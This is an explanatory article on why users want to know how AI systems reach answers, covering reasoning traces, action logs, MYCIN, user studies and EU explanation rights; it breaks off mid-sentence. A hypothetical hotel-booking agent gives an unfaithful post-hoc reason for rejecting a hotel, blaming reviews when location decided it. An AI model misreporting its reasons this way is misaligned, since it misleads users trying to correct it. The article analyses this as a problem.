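# Why users want to know how an AI system arrived at its answer, and what explanation they find useful

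## What can "how the AI got its answer" mean?

People who get an answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system often want to know how the system reached it. Researchers in explainable AI, a field that dates back to the first programs that gave expert advice, still disagree about what counts as an explanation, partly because people can mean different things when they ask this question. A traveller who asks how an AI system chose a hotel may want to know what is good about the hotel, which websites the system read, what it assumed or how sure it is. An engineer who asks the same question may want to know about the arithmetic inside the model.

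### From request to reply

Most AI systems that the public talks to run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model produces each token through a long calculation that uses its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Some models answer directly. Reasoning models first generate working text, in which they restate the problem, try an approach, check intermediate results and abandon what fails. This working text is called the *reasoning trace*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long.

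An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, files and code. An agent's model cannot open a web page by itself. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how the model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and inputs. Other software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model may then reason about the result and request another tool, repeating this loop until it writes a reply instead.

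The interface shows the user part of this, nearly always the reply and often a list of sources. It seldom shows the full reasoning trace. OpenAI hides the trace for its hosted models and instead shows a *reasoning summary*, which is a shortened rewrite of it. Anthropic's current models return either a summary or no reasoning text. A different model writes the summary, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, do output the raw trace, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes.

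### The hotel: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, a traveller asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than €150 a night. The agent runs several searches, opens 31 pages and finds two hotels that meet the conditions. The Harbour costs €118 and is 25 minutes by tram from the old town, while the Garden costs €142 and is in the middle of it. The agent rules out the Harbour because it assumes that a visitor wants to stay in the centre. The traveller never said so, and is going to see a sister who lives two streets from the Harbour. The agent has also found two different cancellation deadlines for the Garden, 24 hours before arrival on a booking site and 72 hours on the hotel's own page. It replies that the Garden is refundable, within budget and close to the sights, and asks the traveller to confirm.

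Everything in that reply is true, but it still leads the traveller to the wrong hotel. The request left out the sister, but D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) argue in *ADEPTS*, a framework for agent design from Meta, that a designer cannot count on users to state a complete and unambiguous goal. The agent therefore has to guess some of what the user wants, and what it guessed is one of six things that an explanation could report.

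| What an explanation could report | In the hotel case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer | The Garden is refundable, costs less than €150 and is central | The model writes them |
| Sources | The 31 pages, including the booking site and the Garden's own page | Software around the model records them |
| Steps taken | The searches and page visits, in order, with what each returned | Software around the model records them |
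| Assumptions and criteria | A central location counted as a requirement | The model writes them, or a person infers them |
| Uncertainty | Two pages disagree about the cancellation deadline | The model writes it, or a person notices the conflict |
| Computation inside the model | The activity in the network that tipped the choice towards the Garden | Researchers infer it with special methods |

The agent's reply to the traveller is a *justification*. It gives reasons for thinking the answer correct, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it. A *process explanation* describes what the system consulted, did, assumed and decided in getting from the request to the answer. Here it could be as short as "Two hotels met your conditions, and I left out the cheaper one because it is outside the centre." That sentence is a weaker recommendation for the Garden, but it would let the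 traveller catch the mistake in seconds.

D'Oro and colleagues want an agent to expose its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions, and they divide transparency into tiers. The algorithmic tier covers how the system is built to pass information along, including its source code and standing instructions. In the verbalized tier, the agent explains in words why it acted as it did. The mechanistic tier involves inspecting the network itself. The traveller could read the agent's entire source code and learn nothing about the Harbour, and a map of the network's activity would hardly be more useful. A sentence in plain words would help, provided it is accurate.

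### What software records and what the model has to write

An *action log* records what an agent did: its tool calls, their inputs and their results. The software that runs the agent's tools is separate from the model, so it can keep this log without relying on the model's own account. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes such a log for developers, which is on by default. It stores which tool the agent called, the arguments, the result where available, how long the call took and whether it failed. These logs grow quickly. In one session that OpenAI documents, a single 97-second turn contains 10 tool calls and 11 model responses, divided among a main agent and two helpers.

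Even a detailed log of the hotel search would leave out the decision that mattered, which was to drop the Harbour. It would show that the agent opened the hotel's page and never went back to it. But dropping a hotel takes no tool call, so the log would record neither the decision nor the reason for it. If the agent had searched for hotels "within 2 km of the centre", the assumption would at least appear in the log as an input, where an attentive person might spot it.

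Similarly, the log shows that the agent fetched 31 pages, but not which of them affected the answer; perhaps three did. The log also contains both cancellation deadlines, but does not mark them as a conflict.

Reasons and assumptions therefore have to come from text that the model generates, and it matters whether the model generates that text before or after its answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) examines both orders. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it is already in the text the model is continuing when it produces the answer. The same paper notes that writing out the steps often makes answers to complex problems more accurate. The trace can therefore contribute to the answer, but it can also leave out what determined that answer.

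A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the answer and is not guaranteed to reflect how the system produced it. Suppose the traveller asks, "Why not the Harbour?" This question calls for a *contrastive explanation*, which explains why the system gave this result and not a particular alternative. The model responds by generating text that fits the conversation, and it may not have access to its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 received the visible messages of earlier turns but not the reasoning behind them. Newer models do receive that reasoning where it is available, which gives them better material but doesn't guarantee that they report it correctly.

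Suppose the agent rejected the Harbour because of its location but tells the traveller that the Harbour has poorer reviews. That may be true, and it may be a fair reason to prefer the Garden. The reply then justifies the choice but fails on *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the output. The traveller can't tell this from the wording.

If the traveller now confirms the Garden, the result is *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, in this case wrong for this traveller's purpose. To measure how well people judge a system's answers, researchers can also calculate *false trust*, the share of wrong answers among those a user accepts as correct. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a user accepts 72 of the good ones and 8 of the bad, false trust is 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent. Yet the user accepted 8 of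 the 20 wrong recommendations, which is 40 per cent. False trust can therefore be low when a system is usually right, even if its users catch few of its errors.

### From rules to read back to fluent accounts

Answers were easier to explain in the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied rules written down from the knowledge of human specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford research program that advised physicians on infections. It asked the physician questions about the patient, and at any question the physician could type WHY to learn why the information was needed, or HOW to learn how the program had established a fact. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, Edward Shortliffe had earlier added a RULE command for debugging, which displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At the weekly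 meetings, the group realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, lists three properties of the organism that it has already established, and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that the category will help to determine the organism's identity. When the physician asks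 HOW it got the result of the gram stain, a laboratory test, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

The program generated these printouts from what the team called a history tree. For every goal, the tree recorded whether the program had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. This log of actions also contained the reasons for them, because MYCIN's reasons were the rules it had used. The program could also answer contrastive questions. If a physician asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it could look up what had stopped the relevant rules from applying. It could also report the certainty value it had given each organism, such as .74 for *E. coli* and .7 for *Bacteroides*.

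MYCIN's process explanations were faithful almost by construction, but it was much weaker on justification. Clancey reported this in 1983 in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, after trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, because nobody had put that reason into the program. MYCIN also often considered one hypothesis before another only because someone had typed the rules in that order. In rules about causes, Clancey found, the certainty numbers generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was not to overlook it, so a physician who took .8 for a probability would have misread it.

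A neural network is trained on examples and holds numerical weights instead of readable rules. A physician would learn nothing from a printout of the weights. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from such networks. Later methods such as LIME and SHAP estimated how much each input contributed to a particular result, for instance how far an applicant's income and debts moved a credit score. These estimates work much better for a model with a fixed list of inputs and a single output than for one that reads 31 web pages and writes a paragraph.

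Language models again give plain-language answers to "why?", but there is no rule behind these answers. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) asked three small models to explain their classifications by picking out the decisive words of a text. The selections agreed closely with human judgement, but nothing guaranteed that they described the model's own decision process. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) proposes the word "exoplanation" instead of "explanation" for a model's account of its own output, because the account does not report the mechanism that produced the output.

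*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that people would fail this standard too. People don't explain a decision by reporting which neurons fired. Both people and language models explain decisions at the level of content, and neither have access to their own mechanisms. The objection is fair, and the traveller was not asking for a report on the network. But an explanation can also be false at the level of content. If the agent ruled out the Harbour because of its location and then blames the reviews, it has given the wrong reason, and a user can understand that error without knowing anything about the network.

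A simple test can sometimes detect that kind of error. The 2024 evaluation of self-explanations had more success with counterfactual ones, which state what change to the input would have changed the result, because one can make the change and see what happens. Each explanation still has to be checked individually. The traveller can repeat the request, add that the location does not matter, and see whether the AI suggests the Harbour.

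## Why do people want to know how an answer was reached?

The traveller in the hotel example needs to know why the agent dropped the Harbour, because knowing this would lead to a better booking. A student, a doctor or someone a bank has turned down may ask a similar question for different reasons. An explanation that helps one of them can be useless to another. An explanation also does not always have to be faithful to be useful.

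### Seven motives

| What the person wants to do | What the explanation has to supply | Does it have to be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the answer | Evidence the person can inspect, such as the page with the price | No, if the evidence holds up |
| Correct or steer the system | The assumption or criterion that decided the result | Yes |
| Predict where the system will fail | How the system tends to behave across many cases | Yes |
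| Learn to do the task | A method that a person can follow | No |
| Answer to others for a decision | Reasons the person can defend, and a record of what happened | The record does; the reasons have to be sound |
| Contest a decision | The data and criteria applied to this person, and what would have changed the result | Yes |
| Satisfy curiosity | Whatever the person happens to wonder about | Yes, if they wonder how the system really did it |

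It is hard to establish that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the system reached its answer, but people who only want to check the answer often don't need this. The traveller can confirm the price on the Garden's page, however the agent found it, and a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. Students may not need a faithful explanation either. A language model may answer a familiar exercise largely from memory, and a truthful report of that would teach a student nothing, whereas a clear worked solution would help, even if the model wrote it afterwards.

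A false explanation does much more harm when the user wants to steer the agent. Suppose again that the agent dropped the Harbour because of its location but says it was because of the reviews. Misled by this, the traveller replies that reviews don't matter. The agent searches again and comes back with the Garden, because the Harbour's location still counts against it.

Someone who wants to predict failures needs to know the agent's general tendencies, which an explanation of a single answer usually can't show. To judge when to distrust the agent, the traveller would have to know that it usually assumes a central location, or that it usually gives booking sites more weight than hotels' own pages. People can learn this from repeated use or published test results. Explanations of individual answers help only if they are accurate and the person sees enough of them to notice a pattern.

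One person can have several of these motives at once. A loan officer who relies on an AI system's credit assessment has to check it, defend it to a manager and perhaps explain it to the applicant. The manager may want the full log, while the applicant is more likely to want to know which figure to dispute.

### Surprise, prediction and control

In *Inconsistency With Prior Knowledge Triggers Children's Causal Explanatory Reasoning* (2010), Cristine Legare, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman showed 80 preschool children events with one outcome that fitted what they already knew and another that contradicted it. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the children were especially likely to explain the contradictory outcome, often by referring to something hidden inside the object.

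If adults using AI systems behave the same way, they will ask most about answers that look odd. This habit is sensible, but it does not protect them from a wrong answer that looks normal. The Garden is central, refundable and within budget, so nothing about it would prompt the traveller to ask about other hotels.

Explanations are useful largely because they help people deal with the next case. Tania Lombrozo argued in *The Structure and Function of Explanations* (2006) that explanations fit new information into what a person already believes, in a way that encourages generalisation. Someone who learns that a plant wilted for lack of water can expect other dry plants to wilt too, and can water them. Likewise, a traveller who learns that the agent treated "central" as a requirement can expect the same on the next trip, and can prevent it with one sentence.

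The same event can also be explained in different ways. *Information that matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanations by three "stances" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, using an alarm clock as the example. The clock buzzes because a circuit closed (the mechanical stance), because it is built to wake its owner at the set time (the design stance), and because the owner wants enough time before work (the intentional stance). All three explanations are true, but only the last two would help someone who wanted to sleep longer.

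People can use the same words to ask for different kinds of explanation. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a psychology paper on overconfidence, gives the example of a person trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. According to the paper, people also mistake their own ability to operate a device for an understanding of its mechanism.

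### Why people think they understand

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that their participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

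*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of that fall comes from the act of explaining. In the second of its three experiments, online participants rated how well they understood a zip, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very thorough). The instructions told them to consider whether they could state precisely how each step causes the next. Then 156 people tried to explain one of the devices, while a control group of 172 typed a description of a bedroom. Everyone then rated all six devices again.

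| Devices rated | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device the participant had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| The five devices the participant had not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| All six devices, control group | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |

Explaining a device lowered people's ratings of their own understanding about twice as much as copying text did. But the control group's ratings also fell, so part of the effect seems to come from answering the same question twice. For the explained device, the difference from the control group was only just significant (p = .046 on a one-tailed test). Trying to explain a zip also made people less sure about helicopters, which is strange if, as the usual account holds, they discover a particular gap in what they know about zips. Meyers and colleagues think people may instead end up feeling generally ignorant.

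The effects in this experiment are small, but other work also supports the broader finding. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes laypeople's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and reports that most people overestimate what they understand. It also notes that science works even though professional scientists may not be so different.

A user who is satisfied with an AI system's account of its work may still have understood little of it. A better test of understanding is to ask the user what the system would do in a slightly different case. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay, suggests that AI could strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up or ask for. The essay bases this argument on earlier research and does not measure the effect.

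Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. An account of which hotels an agent found and which it ruled out is more like a plot than a mechanism, so users may be better at judging whether they have followed it than whether they understand a neural network. This is a guess, because none of these experiments involved AI.

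### Advice that a physician has to answer for

Physicians must be able to defend a treatment to patients and colleagues, even when another person or a program suggested it. By 1980 the MYCIN team and several other groups were building programs to advise physicians, but nobody had systematically asked physicians what such a program should be able to do. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians on this question for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians who had not registered.

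The questionnaire listed 15 possible demands on a computer consultant. Physicians rated each on a scale that Teach and Shortliffe scored from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the results:

| Demand | Rank of 15 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explain diagnostic and treatment decisions to physician users | 1 | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 2 | 1.14 |
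| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 3 | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 7 | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | 13 | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | 14 | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | 15 | −0.80 |

The questionnaire did not ask physicians to choose between explanation and accuracy, so this table does not prove that they valued explanation more. The low-ranked items set a standard of *never* erring, which physicians know no human consultant meets. Teach and Shortliffe reasonably concluded that physicians would accept a program that was as accurate as a human expert if they could question it as they would a colleague. They also predicted that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was.

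Most of the physicians had never used the kind of program they were giving opinions about. Outside the course, 41 per cent of those approached returned the questionnaire. Nearly everyone in the sample had some academic connection, and Teach and Shortliffe admitted they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians. Within the sample, the top ranking looks stable. Specialty, type of practice and computing experience made no significant difference to the demands, and the 29 non-physicians who answered the same questions also put explanation first, with a mean of 1.78.

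It is less clear what kind of explanation they had in mind. Teach and Shortliffe recommend a system that can justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". A physician who has to defend a prescription needs good medical reasons for it, but a persuasive explanation is not much help to a physician trying to find out whether the program has made a mistake.

### People on the receiving end

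A physician can ignore the program's advice, but a job-seeker whom an algorithm has classed as hard to place usually cannot ignore the result. To find out what people in that position would ask, Schmude and colleagues recruited 24 people with little or no experience of AI and asked each to consider one of two systems. Half, who were job-seekers, former job-seekers or employment counsellors, discussed an algorithm designed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work in Austria. The other half, mostly retired people with some care workers and a doctor, discussed a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people at home.

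Each participant played a citizen voting on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question the researcher for 30 minutes. For the last 15 minutes, they had a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. Participants voted 11 to 1 to adopt the wristband. They voted 6 to 5 against the employment algorithm, and one person declined to vote.

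Participants asked about much more than how the systems calculated things. They asked 187 questions about technical specifications, 89 about use in practice, 69 about the wider context, including who was responsible and why anyone wanted the system at all, and 43 about data. Many of the technical questions came only after participants had seen the list, so their count is weak evidence of what participants would have asked unprompted.

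People asked different questions about the two systems. Those who discussed the employment algorithm asked which personal characteristics it considered, and whether a counsellor and a job-seeker could still have a proper conversation. Those who discussed the wristband asked how to charge it and whether they could shower with it. Overall, participants who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it operated. With only two systems and 12 people for each, it is hard to separate the effect of perceived risk from the effects of other differences between the systems.

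A few participants asked about contesting decisions. One job-seeker wanted to see any results about themselves and asked whether there was a right of appeal. A counsellor asked about options for correction. These questions might well have been more common if the participants had just received a decision against them, but they were voting on a system that had not yet affected them.

The answers raised people's confidence more often than their sense of understanding. Nine participants became more confident in their vote, but only four reported understanding the system better, and six reported understanding it less well. Three of the wristband participants became less sure that they understood it but more confident in their decision. A drop in felt understanding is not necessarily bad. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it", and may have been right. The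 accompanying rise in confidence is harder to explain, and participants said little about the reasons for it.

Some participants could tell they were missing something but not what. Others asked what job-centre staff or other people thought of the system, which Schmude and colleagues call outsourcing understanding. This saves effort, and most people do it with medicines and aircraft, but it works only if someone else has examined the system.

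### What European law requires

In the European Union (EU), a person who wants to contest an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase required, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

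The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK asked how the company had reached that result. It told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it relied on trade secrecy to withhold more. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not sufficient, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision took no action against the company.

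A Vienna court then had to work out what the company should disclose. It noticed that the score the company had reported to CK showed very good credit standing, whereas the actual profiling had treated her as too unreliable to pay €10 a month. The explanation appeared to be unfaithful to the real decision, a worse problem than vagueness, and CK could hardly have used it to challenge that decision.

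The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that the main purpose of this right is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain which personal data it used and how, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions a more useful option, which is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

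A company cannot refuse to give an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude such information from disclosure as a general rule.

The ruling concerns credit scoring, but its reasoning would cause difficulties for a company that used a language model to make such decisions. A reasoning trace thousands of words long would probably fail the requirement to be concise and intelligible. A short, plausible post-hoc explanation would meet that requirement, but the company would have to show that the explanation described the principles "actually applied".

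The right applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it doesn't cover a hotel recommendation. But a company cannot always avoid the right by leaving the last step to someone else. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

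Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lets people ask an organisation to explain some decisions based on an AI system's output, even if a person made the decision with the system's help. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must significantly affect the person asking, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

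The starting date of Article 86 has become confusing. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, which gives an organisation an argument for refusing requests for an explanation until December 2027.

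### Does the process matter for its own sake?

In all these cases, people want an explanation so they can use it. Some researchers think people also care how a decision was made, whether or not they can use that knowledge. The best evidence comes from research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the fairness of a procedure separately from its result.

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, reports a well-known experiment in which students were given a work goal. Some could give their opinion before the goal was fixed, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could no longer change the goal, but they still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did. Students also thought it fairer when they were given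 relevant information about the task.

This supports the idea that people value being heard even when they gain nothing by it. It is weaker evidence about explanations, since giving an opinion is not the same as receiving reasons. The students, like CK, were also subject to someone else's authority, whereas a traveller who asks a computer program for a hotel is not, and may not feel slighted if it gives no reasons. The result also implies, uncomfortably, that an organisation can make people feel fairly treated by giving them a hearing that changes nothing.

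*Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Participants valued interpretability, meaning that people can understand how the system reaches its decisions, across many applications. They valued it more when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. When they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, and they did so under those same conditions.

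People would not give up the process so readily if they valued it above all else. But the choice in such a survey is artificial, because the researchers tell participants how accurate each system is. In ordinary use, nobody tells people how likely the answer in front of them is to be right. One of the main reasons people want an explanation is to decide whether to believe the answer, and a stated accuracy figure already helps them decide. Someone can therefore prefer the more accurate system in the survey and, without contradiction, still ask for reasons when the accuracy is unknown. Average accuracy also does little to reassure someone like CK, who believes that the system got her own case wrong.

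People say they want explanations almost everywhere when no trade-off is involved. *Study on Criteria for Explainable AI for Laypeople* (Zylowski, 2022) surveyed 103 people in German-speaking countries, who rated statements from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (fully agree). On average, they gave 4.35 to the statement that it is important to know how an AI reached a decision or recommendation, and only 2.27 to the statement that nobody need care about the method if the results are good. They also agreed, at 4.16, that for them to trust an AI, it should disclose its internal workings even if they would not understand everything. They could not check much themselves with such a disclosure, but they may have hoped that somebody else would.

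Agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and 51 per cent of these "laypeople" worked in IT. The same survey suggests that their interest may be limited in practice. They agreed, with an average of 4.08, that comprehensible explanations would make them curious enough to consult them in non-critical situations too. But when Zylowski asked whether they would try out many "what if" cases before an easy decision, such as choosing a film for the evening, the average fell to 1.99.

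## What do users ask about an AI system's answers, and when do they not ask?

In surveys, most people say they want to know how an AI system reached its answer. But when they can ask a system anything, they ask mainly about the subject, then about sources, and only occasionally about how the system reached its answer. They ask about this more when they see a system do something they did not expect.

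### The XAI question bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled the XAI (explainable AI) question bank, a catalogue of questions that users might ask, grouped into nine main types. The examples below are invented questions from someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected.

| Type | What the person wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data the system learned from | Whose past loans did the system learn from? |
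| Output | What the result is and how to use it | Is this a final decision or advice to the loan officer? |
| Performance | How often and in what way the system errs | How often does it reject people who would have repaid? |
| How | The system's overall logic | What does it look at when it assesses an applicant? |
| Why | The reason for this result | Why did it reject me? |
| Why not | The reason it did not give another result | Why did it not approve me, when it approved my brother? |
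| What if | The effect of a particular change | What would happen if I borrowed €5,000 less? |
| How to be that | The smallest change that would give another result | What would I have to change to get the loan? |
| How to still be this | The changes that would leave the result as it is | How much more could I earn and still be rejected? |

Liao and colleagues started by reviewing the explanations that existing algorithms could produce and working out which question each one answered. For instance, a method that ranks the factors behind a prediction answers "Why". They then asked 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM which of these questions the users of their products raised.

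The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and 124 of them fit the nine types. Another 22 were specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 led to extra categories, such as questions about what a term means, how the system will change and what results other people got.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about demand comes from practitioners' reports of what users ask. These practitioners all worked for one company, mostly on products for analysis and decision support. They often ranked "Why" and "Why not" questions at the top, and such questions came up for every product. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Many thought lay users would struggle to interpret an accuracy figure, and one noted that users would have to check the results anyway. Only three of the user questions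 were about what would change a result. Few commercial products offered that kind of explanation at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen.

One practitioner worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know why a delivery would be late so they could decide what to do next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. Another practitioner, who designed a tool for doctors, said the doctors disliked explanations of the system's own rationale because these amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it".

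### Follow-up questions to a chatbot

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) collected questions directly from users in an experiment on when people rely on wrong answers. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. Half of the answers included an explanation of why the answer was correct, and half included links to sources; some had both and some had neither. Participants could then write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied.

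They wrote a question in about 39 per cent of cases, roughly 960 in total. Kim and colleagues classified a random sample of 200, placing some questions in more than one category.

| What the follow-up was about | Share of the 200 questions |
|---|---|
| Something directly related to the answer | 36.0% |
| Something beyond the original question | 17.5% |
| Sources, links or evidence | 17.5% |
| Doubt based on intuition | 9.5% |
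| An explanation of the answer | 5.5% |
| Why the stated fact is so | 4.5% |
| How the system arrived at the answer | 3.5% |
| A gap or conflict between the answer and its sources | 3.5% |
| Quotations from sources, or summaries of them | 2.0% |
| A contradiction within the explanation | 1.5% |
| The original question again | 1.0% |

The 3.5 per cent who asked how the system arrived at its answer asked seven questions in total. Five times as many asked for sources. The experiment's design does not explain this difference, because participants saw as many answers without explanations as without sources. No answer came with an account of how Theta had reached it, so every participant had reason to ask for one.

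Requests for sources and questions about process overlap. One participant asked, "What sources are you using for your answer?" Kim and colleagues count this as a request for sources, but it is also a question about process, because a process explanation includes what the system consulted. If every request for sources counted as a question about process, the share of process questions would rise from 3.5 per cent to as much as a fifth.

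People asked most when Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources. After a correct answer of this kind, 71 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up, compared with 13 per cent when a correct answer came with both. They also asked more when they disagreed. Participants who rejected a wrong answer wrote a follow-up 67.5 per cent of the time. Those who accepted a wrong answer most needed to ask but didn't know it, and they wrote a follow-up only 33.4 per cent of the time, the same rate as those who accepted a correct one.

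These were trivia questions drawn from facts in children's books, and participants knew the answers wouldn't affect them. They also never saw a reply to their follow-ups. People might well ask more about how the system reached its answer if the answer concerned their health or money.

### An assistant built to explain

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) gave users ample opportunity to ask how an AI system reached its predictions. Participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI system that was right about seven of the ten. One group of 61 could question an assistant powered by a language model about each prediction. The assistant suggested five questions based on the question bank, including which features mattered most and how little the applicant's profile would have to change to reverse the prediction.

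The group made 1,946 queries, or about 32 each. Around 40 per cent came from the five suggested questions. Apart from some gibberish and irrelevant text, the queries were mainly of three kinds. Users asked for explanations, using the suggested questions or similar ones, exchanged pleasantries such as "Thank you", and asked for the assistant's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. Users who asked for an opinion were requesting another verdict instead of the reasons for the first one, which doesn't help them judge the first.

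The total probably overstates how curious participants were, because they had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each application before they could move on. If each query produced one explanation, this requirement would account for 20 of the 32 queries. Only a few people asked for more than three explanations on any one application.

The suggestions also influenced which questions people asked. In two other versions of the assistant, users chose from fixed menus and could not type. They asked how a particular feature affects creditworthiness in general about 14 times each, whereas people who could type, and who saw the suggestions in random order, asked this fewer than four times. He and colleagues think the fixed order of the menus may have caused this. If a company counts clicks on suggested questions, the results may reflect how it arranged the menu rather than what its users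 want to know.

Asking more questions did not lead to better decisions. People with the language-model assistant spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, against 22 minutes for people who saw only the predictions, but the two groups were about equally accurate, at 63 and 62 per cent. The AI system alone would have scored 70 per cent. When a user's first judgement was right and the AI system was wrong, people without explanations kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time, compared with only 11 per cent for people with the assistant. He and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth contributed. They recruited the assistant group after planning the main experiment, so this comparison is somewhat weaker than the others.

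### Questions to a car

People ask different questions when a system acts than when it states a fact. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) showed 17 people six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen and told them they were passengers in a fully autonomous car. Human drivers had actually been at the wheel. Two videos showed a crash, two a near-crash and two an uneventful drive. After each video, participants could type questions to the car, and a researcher posing as the car replied.

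They asked more than 300 questions, which Molaei and colleagues sorted by purpose:

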